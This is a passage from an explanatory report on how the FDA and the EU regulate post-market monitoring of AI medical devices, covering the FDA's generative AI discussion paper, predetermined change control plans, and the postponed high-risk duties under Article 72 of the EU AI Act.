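In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which again asked for views on monitoring after release. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper's approach rates a device by how independently it acts and how serious an error would be. Both affect how much harm a missed failure could do, because a person has less chance to catch a mistake when the device acts alone. In October, the agency included AI among its priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

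The FDA also lets manufacturers agree on updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to Rotalinti and colleagues, such a plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will validate them and how it will reverse an update that worsens performance.

The European Union has gone further with Article 72 of its AI Act, which will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. Rotalinti and colleagues expect AI medical devices to count as high-risk. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Until then, makers of AI medical devices have to monitor them after sale under the EU's older Medical Device Regulation.
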